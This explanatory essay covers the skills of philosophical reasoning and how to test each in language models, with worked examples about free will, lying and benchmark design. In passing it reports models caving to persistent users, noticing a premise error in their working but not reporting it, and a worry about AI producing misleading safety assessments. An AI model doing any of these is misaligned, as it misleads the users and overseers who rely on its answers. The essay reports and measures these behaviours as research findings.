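# The component skills of philosophical reasoning and how to test each in AI systems

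## What philosophical skill consists of

Philosophical skill is the ability to make progress on questions that have no agreed answer and no agreed method for finding one. It includes several abilities that people usually exercise together, such as explaining what a concept means, finding counterexamples to a definition, spotting hidden assumptions and judging how strong an argument is. Philosophers have long taught and practised these abilities, but the interest in testing each one separately is recent. Much of it comes from artificial intelligence research, where people want to know how well language models reason about questions whose answers nobody can look up.

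A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out extended working before answering.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one for which we have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but on which we can make progress by considering and debating arguments. Its prime examples include free will and consciousness. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is not a conceptual question, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it, and neither is whether a given chemical causes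 cancer. In voting theory, whether a set of axioms is inconsistent is a mathematical question, but what makes a voting rule good is a conceptual one.

The condition about progress excludes questions that argument can't help answer, such as whether a certain beach held an even number of grains of sand a thousand years ago. The evidence that philosophy meets this condition is indirect. Cooper and colleagues concede that few large philosophical debates have ended, but opponents often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

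### Nine skills at work on one argument

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. An old argument draws a conclusion from it about blame:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise (the alternatives premise).
2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise (the determinism premise).
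3. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

Conceptual analysis means stating the conditions under which a concept applies and checking them against cases. A storm can be "responsible" for a broken roof, but the argument needs a narrower sense, in which a person is responsible roughly when others may fairly blame or praise them. How natural the alternatives premise seems depends partly on what "fairly" means. It will seem less natural to someone who thinks blame is justified because it changes later conduct than to someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve it.

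A counterexample is a case that a proposed definition classifies wrongly. The alternatives premise says that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. This is a necessary condition for responsibility, so it works as part of a definition. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a counterexample to it. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and will force him at the first sign that Jones will decide against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible.

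The determinism premise rests on two unstated premises. To get from "the past and the laws fix what Anna does" to "Anna could not have done otherwise", one has to assume that nobody has any say over the distant past or the laws of nature, and that a person with no say over something has no say over what follows from it. Once these premises are stated, people can challenge them.

A question can also contain a presupposition, a claim that it takes for granted and without which it has no straightforward answer. "Why do courts still punish people, when nobody is responsible?" presupposes that nobody is responsible. The argument does not establish this, because its conclusion is only that nobody is responsible *if* determinism is true. A good answer corrects the presupposition before discussing why courts punish people.

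The word "could" is also ambiguous. "Anna could have stayed at home" may mean that she would have stayed if she had chosen to, which can be true even if determinism is. It may also mean that staying was open to her with the past and the laws exactly as they were, which determinism rules out. Anyone who accepts the alternatives premise in the weaker sense and the determinism premise in the stronger one has been misled by an equivocation, the use of one word in two senses that makes a bad argument look valid. Part of the disagreement over free will might be a merely verbal dispute, in which people disagree only because they use "could" differently.

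Making that diagnosis first requires noticing confusion, which means sensing that something is wrong before trying to answer or defend anything. A reader who finds both premises of an argument obvious but its conclusion absurd has a reason to stop, even without knowing yet where the problem is.

Philosophical skill also includes judging how much weight each reply deserves. A defender of the argument can answer the charge of equivocation by using the stronger sense of "could" throughout. The argument is then valid, but the alternatives premise loses whatever support it drew from the everyday sense. Frankfurt's case challenges the premise in this stronger sense, so it is probably the more central objection, although it depends on a judgement about Jones that some philosophers reject.

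Frankfurt's case was itself a new argument, and it prompted others. In the 1980s and 1990s, Robert Kane and David Widerker, among others, asked how Black can foresee what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes determinism, and a defender of the argument need not grant that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Coming up with an objection like this is a different skill from weighing existing arguments.

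All this should leave most people uncertain, with some credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) in each of several views. Suppose someone gives the alternatives premise a credence of 0.7 and the determinism premise 0.8, and "could" has the same sense in both. The probability that at least one premise is false is then at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so their credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.5. A credence of 0.3 would be a mistake, and we can see this without knowing whether anyone has free will.

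| Skill | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing a concept | A concept and some cases | Conditions for applying it that fit the cases |
| Finding a counterexample | A definition or general principle | A case that it classifies wrongly |
| Finding an unstated premise | An argument with a gap | The claim that the argument needs |
| Detecting a false presupposition | A question | The false claim that the question takes for granted |
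| Recognising equivocation and verbal disputes | An argument or a disagreement | The word at fault and its different senses |
| Noticing confusion | A question, a text or one's own account | A signal that it does not make sense, and roughly where |
| Weighing arguments | A position and arguments for or against it | A judgement of how much each argument matters |
| Holding calibrated credence | Rival views and the arguments about them | Probabilities that fit together and match the evidence |
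| Producing new arguments | A debate as it stands | A relevant argument that nobody has yet made |

Testers can often check such outputs without settling the underlying philosophical question. Whether the nine rows correspond to nine separate abilities is an empirical question.

### Having a skill and using it

A student who can find counterexamples when asked to on an exam may still accept a bad definition she reads in a newspaper. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this distinction for AI systems, between capability and disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to eventually become capable of good philosophy by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

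Cooper and colleagues give an example in which a model seems to state a relevant point without using it. Someone offers the following argument as a derivation of an "ought" from purely descriptive facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because that premise only reports a belief. The moral claim enters with the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. Three human raters gave the objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave it 0.9, although its working included the remark that the premise describes what someone believes.

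Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, a wrong verdict after little thought. Worked examples in the prompt could get models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors, which suggests that the models had some ability they were not using. Switching on a reasoning mode, by contrast, sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the scores of these 2025 models, generally by little. The researchers' best guess is that developers train reasoning modes mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training does not carry over to philosophy.

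Training might also suppress a model's disposition to question widely accepted ideas. Cooper and colleagues call such questioning "an essential philosophical skill" and worried that safety training could make models worse at it. They saw no sign of this in their ranking, since the generally stronger models also judged arguments better. But judging arguments on request is a weak test of whether a model questions accepted ideas without being asked.

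### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), an early case that alignment depends on philosophy, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. People might solve these problems in advance and program in the answers. They might learn to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning and program in that understanding, or have AI learn philosophical reasoning from humans. They might halt technological progress for a long period of reflection, or build obedient AIs that protect users who care about philosophy until those users have worked out the answers. Dai thinks competition and poor coordination make it hard to reach any of these outcomes without something going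 wrong. In the comments, he grants a significant chance that solving the problems well enough will not be so hard, but he would not rely on it.

He also fears that AI systems' philosophical ability may lag behind their technical ability, because developers may put more resources into what the market pays for. In 2026 an interviewer at Forethought, a research organisation, discussed with him whether AI systems' philosophical competence must fall dangerously behind their coding, mathematics and science. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) gives a further reason to expect unevenness. In it, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state that changes how one does both. Machine learning could perhaps approximate the evaluation, but there is little training data for the proposing, and nobody can observe the hidden state.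 A tempting shortcut is to train a model to judge arguments and then search for the ones it rates highest, but Dai sees no way to be confident that this would be safe in the long run. The table above omits his hidden state because it describes what a thinker can do at one time, not how years of argument change the thinker.

The more immediate worry concerns alignment research, much of which Carlsmith wants AI systems to do because human researchers may be too few and too slow. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people check it. They check some research by seeing whether a number went up, and normal science through experiments and proofs. For what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they have to rely on "just thinking about it", and humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement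 that way. Some alignment research is conceptual. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that even AI systems that are not sabotaging anything could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, because human judgement of such work is systematically flawed.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, give a practical reason for measuring the ability. Models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can check the answer by experiment or proof, and reducing the risks of advanced AI involves many such tasks. Much may therefore depend on how early AI can help with them relative to when it acquires dangerous abilities, and improving a skill selectively requires a way to measure it. Their index combines scores for judging arguments, for consistency in stated beliefs and preferences, and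 for reasoning about decision theory, so it bears directly on only two rows of the table.

AI systems may also need these skills to guide their own conduct. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that can predict how a person will respond to every possible phrasing. It has to decide which ways of influencing people count as manipulative, in situations that no human has faced. It cannot always ask the person, because its wording may determine the answer. But Carlsmith also says that nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people or lie about its motives, and that people need not answer every philosophical question now.

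An uneven set of skills could help or hinder moral progress, depending on which skills are weak. Suppose an ethics committee believes that nobody may cause severe suffering merely to benefit others, that pigs can suffer severely, and that painful medical experiments on pigs are permissible. A system good at finding unstated premises but poor at weighing would identify the assumption that animal suffering counts for less. The committee could then examine that assumption, but only if it noticed it among thirty trivial objections presented as equally important. A system good at coherence but poor at noticing confusion might make the committee's policy consistent in the easiest way, by dropping the concern for animals.

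In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that careful reflection only makes beliefs more coherent, so a reasoner with wrong starting points may stay wrong. Human oversight may not correct this. Another Forethought podcast discussed the risk that people who select against moral reasoning with "weird" results could lock in something mediocre.

### A rival division

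Thane Ruthenis's prize-winning essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024) identifies philosophical reasoning with deriving a new ontology, or conceptual scheme. On this view, a good ontology describes a domain with few concepts, predicts it fairly accurately and covers nearly all its cases. Phlogiston, the substance that burning supposedly released, failed this standard. It had to have negative mass in metals, which gain weight when they burn, but positive mass in other materials.

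Ruthenis offers a tentative formal version. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the detailed facts about a system, for instance the states of small patches of a spinning gear, and let H be a high-level description, such as the gear's material and speed. H is a good ontology if, given H, the details become roughly independent of one another:

P(L₁, L₂, … | H) ≈ P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × …

Once you know the material and the speed, you can learn almost nothing more about one patch from another. Finding H is philosophical reasoning, but working out consequences with an H you already have is not, however much intelligence it takes.

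By this standard, much of the work on the determinism argument takes its concepts as given. Replacing the concept of responsibility would be more philosophical. Gary Watson did something like this in 1996, when he separated whether an act expresses the agent's own values from whether others may fairly hold the agent to account for it. The ability to do otherwise may matter only to accountability.

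Ruthenis's account can explain how physics, economics and psychology grew out of philosophy into separate fields, which the list of nine skills does not. It fits conceptual questions less well. Accurate prediction is part of his standard, and a conceptual question has no accessible answer to check a prediction against, so no failed prediction will show that Watson's distinction is wrong, as failed predictions showed chemists that phlogiston was. The account is also hard to turn into a test, because Ruthenis thinks that deriving a useful ontology takes a wealth of examples and is usually a task for whole fields, while a test item has to fit into minutes or hours. Each of the nine skills can be tested in about that time, but a system could do well on all of them and still never propose a better set of concepts.

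## What a test of a single skill requires

A tester sees only a system's answers and has to infer the skill from them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe this as a gap between performance, or how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. Performance is fallible evidence of competence. A model that lacks the skill may produce a famous counterexample from memory, and a model that has it may fail for an unrelated reason, such as an awkward answer format.

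### Four ways to score an answer

The most clear-cut method is to plant a fault whose location the tester knows. A tester could write the determinism argument with "could" in the weaker sense in one premise and the stronger sense in the other, then check whether a system names that word as the fault. The tester can score the answer without deciding whether anyone is responsible for anything. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, planted faults in 1,200 mathematics problems. One problem gives the share of a library's books that are in German as 10% and later as 20%.

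Planted faults only show whether a system finds the kinds of fault that testers think of. Faults in real arguments are often harder to see, since the people who made the arguments missed them too. A planted fault must also be genuine. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model had to find the total value of some goods without being told their price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that nobody could determine the total. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42. The paper treats this as accepting a made-up price, but "given that" can also mean "suppose that", in which case $42 is correct. Answers to other items are better evidence, because in those the models wrongly said that the invented premise came from the passage they had read.

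To test a skill that produces judgements, testers can compare a model's ratings of arguments with experts' ratings, as Cooper and colleagues did for their dataset. The experts need not agree about the underlying question. In a trial with several raters, Cooper and colleagues closely agreed on the strength of a critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. But the score measures agreement with particular experts, so a model would lose points for noticing something they had all missed. Noise in the ratings also lowers the best achievable score. Cooper and colleagues expect that ideal judgement would earn only about 85 on a scale where 100 means reproducing the human ratings exactly.

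Testers don't need experts if they check a model's answers against one another. Suppose a model gives "people have free will" a probability of 0.4 and "people have free will and determinism is true" a probability of 0.5. At least one of these is wrong, because two claims together cannot be more probable than either one alone. An inconsistency proves that there is a mistake, but not which answer is wrong. Consistency proves much less, because a model can give 0.5 to every claim and to its negation, so that the two always correctly add up to 1, without any reasoning about either. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. Among four small models tested on 204 logic problems, the two that looked best on a single measure scored well because of opposite faults, since one declined to commit itself and the other committed itself too readily.

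New arguments are harder to score, because there may be no planted fault to find and no earlier rating to match. Experts can compare two outputs without being told who or what wrote them, but the one they prefer may still be poor, and a fluent style may sway them. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of critiques from their raters, but found that it was often obvious when a language model had written one. Rating was also slow in their study, taking about 5 to 15 minutes for even a short critique.

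### Why faulty items need sound twins

On a test that contains only bad arguments, a model that labels every argument bad gets full marks. Each bad argument therefore needs a sound counterpart that matches it as closely as possible in topic, length and wording. Linguists use similar pairs to test grammar. In an example that Millière and Buckner discuss, a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "is".

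*Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tested four language models on sets of statements about one another's truth. Some of these sets are circular but consistent, and each of those has a non-circular twin. The models called the circular sets inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than their twins. If the test had contained only real contradictions, this tendency to call circular sets inconsistent would have looked like skill at detecting contradictions.

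With both kinds of item, testers can calculate a hit rate, the share of faulty items that a model calls faulty, and a false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that it calls faulty. Signal detection theory uses the two rates to separate sensitivity from bias. It assumes that the test-taker forms an impression of how suspicious each item is and says "faulty" when the impression passes a threshold. Faulty items seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

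d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that flags sound and faulty items equally often has a d′ of 0. Bias depends on where the threshold lies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, uses the standard measure:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

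A negative c means that the model is quick to say "faulty". Here are two invented models, each tested on equal numbers of sound and faulty items:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 1.282 − 0.524 ≈ 0.76 | −0.90 | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 10% | 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81 | 0.38 | 80% |

Model A catches more faults than Model B, but only because it flags nearly every item. Model B is much better at telling faulty items from sound ones.

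In real models the threshold can move a long way while sensitivity stays the same. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models gave in to a user who disagreed with them. Giving in counts as a hit if the user is right and a false alarm if the user is wrong. When the user appealed to authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in 55.5% of the time to users who were right and 5.3% of the time to users who were wrong. When the user simply persisted, the rates rose to 82.8% and 21.3%. Persistence made the model more likely to concede but no better at recognising when it should, since sensitivity (d′) was 1.72 in both cases while the threshold (c) fell from 0.73 to −0.07.

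The formula for d′ assumes that the impressions of sound and faulty items are equally spread out, which may not be true. It also fails at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of "faulty" verdicts and 1 to the number of items, so a model with no false alarms on 50 sound items gets a rate of 0.5/51, or about 1%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction to measure how well people recognise AI teammates.

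### Three reasons for missing a fault

Suppose someone asks a model, "Why did Frankfurt think his case proved that determinism is false?" Frankfurt didn't think that, but the model answers without objecting. It may have failed to detect the false presupposition, detected it without pointing it out, or lacked information about Frankfurt's view.

Testers can use two versions of the same item to distinguish a failure to detect a faulty premise from a failure to report it. One version contains only the question, and the other adds an instruction to check the premises for errors. A model that reports the error in neither version probably cannot detect it, at least if it has the relevant knowledge. If the model reports the error only when instructed to check, it can apparently detect it, but in the other version it either didn't check or didn't report what it found.

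Li and colleagues found a gap of at least 26 percentage points between the two versions for each of the fifteen models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier. o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had the largest gap, reporting 4.0% of the faults unprompted and 74.2% when told to check. These figures would be more convincing if the researchers had also given the models sound problems with the same instruction, because a model that flags 74% of faulty problems might also flag 70% of sound ones, which would mean it can barely tell them apart.

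In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested small models on questions that real people had asked online, some of which contained false presuppositions. When instructed to check the premises, the models also challenged 57% of the sound questions. A full test therefore needs a faulty and a sound version of each item, each given with and without the instruction.

Even with all four versions, testers can't be sure whether a model had already noticed the fault when it answered unprompted. Sometimes its working shows that it had. Li and colleagues saw reasoning models notice an inconsistency while working through a problem and then leave it out of the answer. Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, with 125 prompts that asserted or assumed falsehoods. The model gave 29 wrong answers,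 and in 25 of these cases the researchers could read the true answer from its internal states. It correctly answered all 20 control prompts, which had true premises. But as Millière and Buckner point out about such methods in general, finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Researchers also have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

When a task requires knowledge the model may lack, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the score. In the Frankfurt example, a tester could separately ask the model what Frankfurt's case was meant to show. If the model doesn't know, its failure to object is weak evidence of how well it detects false presuppositions.

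Another solution is to put the necessary information in the prompt. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eleven models 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, along with the data needed to judge them. In one, a user wants a book in type larger than 12 point, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. GPT-5.5 flagged only 59.6% of the requests, and missing knowledge can't explain most of the failures. When it did flag a request, it scored an average of 0.92 out of 1 for identifying the cause. A single score for the whole response wouldn't have shown that the model's main weakness was failing to raise the problem.

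### Contamination and surface cues

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. Philosophy tests are especially prone to it because so many textbooks use the same examples. Asking for a counterexample to the alternatives premise may test only whether a model has memorized Frankfurt's. A tester could instead change Frankfurt's story so that Black cannot force Jones. Jones could then have done otherwise, so the case is no longer a counterexample, and a model that relies on memorization will probably miss the difference.

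High scores on widely used tests are therefore hard to interpret. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. They say it is generally unknown whether such results are due to better abilities or contamination. Bean and colleagues recommend checking for contamination when a test is created and keeping some items back. Cooper and colleagues require researchers to request access to their rated arguments, which the research organisation Epoch AI notes are not public. Restricting access reduces the risk of contamination, but doesn't help if the arguments come from published books.

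A model can also succeed on new items by using surface cues, which are features that happen to correlate with the right answer. In one dataset that Wagner examined, the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources. A simple program that checked only which words a question contained could tell the two kinds apart in about 87% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On the questions that people had asked online, which all came from one forum, the figure was 59%. Running such a program on a new test is an easy way to find out whether models could pass it without understanding the questions.

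Length and style can be cues too. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and the long ones that models wrote are disproportionately weak. The researchers suspect that a model could score well just by recognising whether a person or a model wrote each critique.

### Language models as judges

Free-text answers take a long time to mark, so testers often use another language model as the judge. How far they can trust it depends on what it has to do. If the tester planted a fault and tells the judge where it is, the judge only has to check whether the answer mentions it. If the judge has to decide how good a new objection is, it needs the same skill that the test measures. Claude Opus 4's score of 0.9 for the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia is an example of a serious error in this kind of judging. Examples seem to help,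 since Cooper and colleagues say that a model judge rates a new argument fairly accurately when they show it three rated arguments against the same position.

Chen and colleagues used three model judges, whose agreement with each other was 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On a sample of 500 responses, two graduate students agreed with the judges' combined verdict 82.6% of the time. The students' agreement with the judges is more informative than the judges' agreement with each other, since models with similar training may agree because they make the same mistakes.

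### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A test called "finding counterexamples" has low construct validity if models can pass it by recalling counterexamples from textbooks, however careful the scoring is.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with the help of 29 experts. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. Nearly every article had at least one weakness. The review left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and when two experts assessed the same article, they agreed only moderately.

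Most of the benchmarks (61.2%) treated their target as a combination of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each ability separately, which is the reason to test philosophical skills one at a time. But having a separate test for each skill doesn't guarantee that the skills are distinct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and that the pattern of scores should distinguish that ability from others.

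## Analysing a concept

Philosophers often analyse a concept by the method of cases, in which they revise the proposed conditions whenever these conflict with their verdicts on particular cases. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) gives a simple first definition of lying: "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true." An actor who announces on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark meets this condition without lying, so it is not sufficient. One could add that the speaker must intend to deceive someone. But suppose a college punishes only those who confess, so a student tells the dean "I didn't cheat", even though he knows the dean has seen film of him cheating. He isn't trying to deceive anyone, yet many philosophers say that he is lying. If they are right, an intention to deceive is not necessary for lying.

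A complete analysis of lying would state conditions that all lies meet and nothing else does. Some concepts may not have such an analysis. Wittgenstein thought that games only resemble one another in overlapping ways, and *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls the lack of uncontroversial definitions perhaps the most pressing objection to the theory that concepts are structured by such conditions. So a model that declines to define "game" in one sentence has not necessarily failed.

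### Describing a concept or improving it

Conceptual analysis tries to describe a concept that people already have. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a different aim, which he called explication. Explication replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The new concept should resemble the old one, but also be exact, useful for stating general truths and as simple as the other requirements allow. The zoologists' concept of a fish, for instance, excludes whales, which many people once called fish. It is wrong about whales as an analysis of the older everyday concept, but it succeeds as an explication because biologists can say much more that is true of all the animals it still includes.

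Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, traces conceptual engineering to the convictions that some concepts promote worthy moral or political goals while others hinder them, and that philosophers should design better concepts as well as analyse existing ones. For example, someone might propose that "lying" should cover misleading people with carefully chosen true statements, because this can do the same harm. Objecting that the change would have bad effects, or that nobody would adopt it, is better than objecting that most people distinguish lying from misleading, which doesn't refute the proposal. Stokhof also asks who has the authority to decide which concepts are better.

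A model asked only "What is lying?" could reasonably pursue any of these aims, so a tester who plans to mark its answer against everyday judgments about what counts as lying should say so in the prompt. Because the aim isn't always obvious even to researchers, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that its definition of "AI assistant" is conceptual engineering.

### Four operations

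Someone who understands a concept can usually define it, classify cases, produce an instance and repair a near-miss, and a tester can set each as a separate task. For example, a haiku, in the schoolbook sense, is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. A tester could ask an AI system to state this rule, decide whether a given poem follows it, write a haiku (perhaps on a set subject), and turn a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables into a haiku.

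Classification tests need to guard against a model ignoring the definition in the prompt and relying on what it already associates with the word. *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (2023) treats a model's verdict as depending on both the definition and these associations. A tester can separate the two influences by supplying an unusual definition, such as one on which misleading true statements are lies. A model will call these statements lies if it applies the definition, but not if it relies on the ordinary meaning.

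Teachers often take a correct definition as evidence that a student can also use the concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain when this is justified. They define a keystone as a smallest set of questions such that any *person* who answers them all correctly would also correctly judge every other possible definition or instance of the concept. Keystones exist because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and also write faulty haikus. But if a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still fail elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

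The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table gives the failure rates on the other three operations, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 means no better than guessing.

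| Model | Classifying | Producing | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

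*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling inflates the results. The models in fact misclassified about 28% of the examples. (The post also halves the other two columns, although the researchers mention doubling only for classification.) The post also objects that people can often define a concept without being able to apply it well. This is a more serious problem, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their test to people. They looked through the models' mistakes and judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't have made them. That is plausible for rhyme schemes, but less so for the psychological biases, where models had to spot fallacies in messages from a Reddit forum and the correct answers were based on experts' opinions.

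The table suggests that a model can do well at one operation and poorly at another. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, had the lowest failure rate at classifying, though not by a meaningful margin, and tied for the highest at repairing. Its failure rate at repairing was much higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and measurement error could not easily explain the difference.

All seven models are now old. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with their reasoning modes off, on judging whether an item is acceptable and listing the acceptable items. On the simplest kind of problem, both models scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing, and Claude Opus 4.8 only 0.08 lower. On computer code, however, both models had a large gap between judging and listing.

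Gaps also vary a lot between tests of the same subject. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models that can tell what a character in a story believes or knows also use this to predict or judge what the character does. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour correctly. On another, no model had a gap above 8.5 percentage points. Changing the prompt closed part of the gap, so the models sometimes failed to use an ability they had.

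### Using the same concept to write and to judge

A model that fails to apply its own definition might misunderstand the concept consistently or use it differently from one task to the next. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether the result was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, the worst of nine models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03.

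Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended this approach to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 491 concepts that the models themselves had identified in benchmark questions. A model wrote something to meet a requirement, and the same model then judged whether it did. The researchers corrected the rate of agreement for chance:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

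If a model agrees with itself on 80% of yes-or-no items, where chance would give 50%, its adjusted agreement is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Models averaged 0.89 when they wrote an example of a concept, but only 0.67 when they wrote a non-example and 0.60 when they listed several examples. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on non-examples, which is worse than chance. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line of a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that the line had all of these attributes.

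These scores are hard to interpret as measures of a fixed trait of a model. GPT-4o, the least consistent model in the earlier study, was nearly perfect on several of the newer tests, which used different concepts and prompts. A tendency to answer "yes" can also look like consistency when the second question is whether the output meets the requirement. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

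A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after an adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions. With only ten models, this could easily be due to another difference between them, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. Much of the link also came from one test, which checks whether a model endorses its own answer when the explanation is incomplete. Some of the medical mistakes were also omissions, such as missing safety warnings, so the link may have little to do with consistency in general.

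### Scoring an analysis on new cases

Drucker and Mahowald had models carry out the whole classical procedure, starting from simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, expert and forgiving. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. The instructions ruled out changing the subject, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions. In the longest runs, three models (GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) took turns at random for 50 rounds. The definitions' accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95. Many turned into lists of special cases despite the instructions. In separate runs with Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the requirement that an expert must understand principles appeared and disappeared about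 four times per run.

This doesn't isolate skill at revising, because many of the counterexamples were bad, and accommodating a bad counterexample often makes a definition worse. The accuracy scores also depend on a single model's judgement.

A better test would score a definition by how well it predicts people's verdicts on cases that weren't used to write it. To test an analysis of lying, a tester could collect 60 short stories and people's verdicts on whether the speaker in each one lied. The tester gives the model 30 of the stories with their verdicts and asks it to write a definition. A second copy of the model then classifies the other 30 stories using only that definition. A definition that just lists the first 30 cases would do badly. The stories and the task should use an invented word in place of "lie", so that neither copy can rely on what it learned about lying in training.

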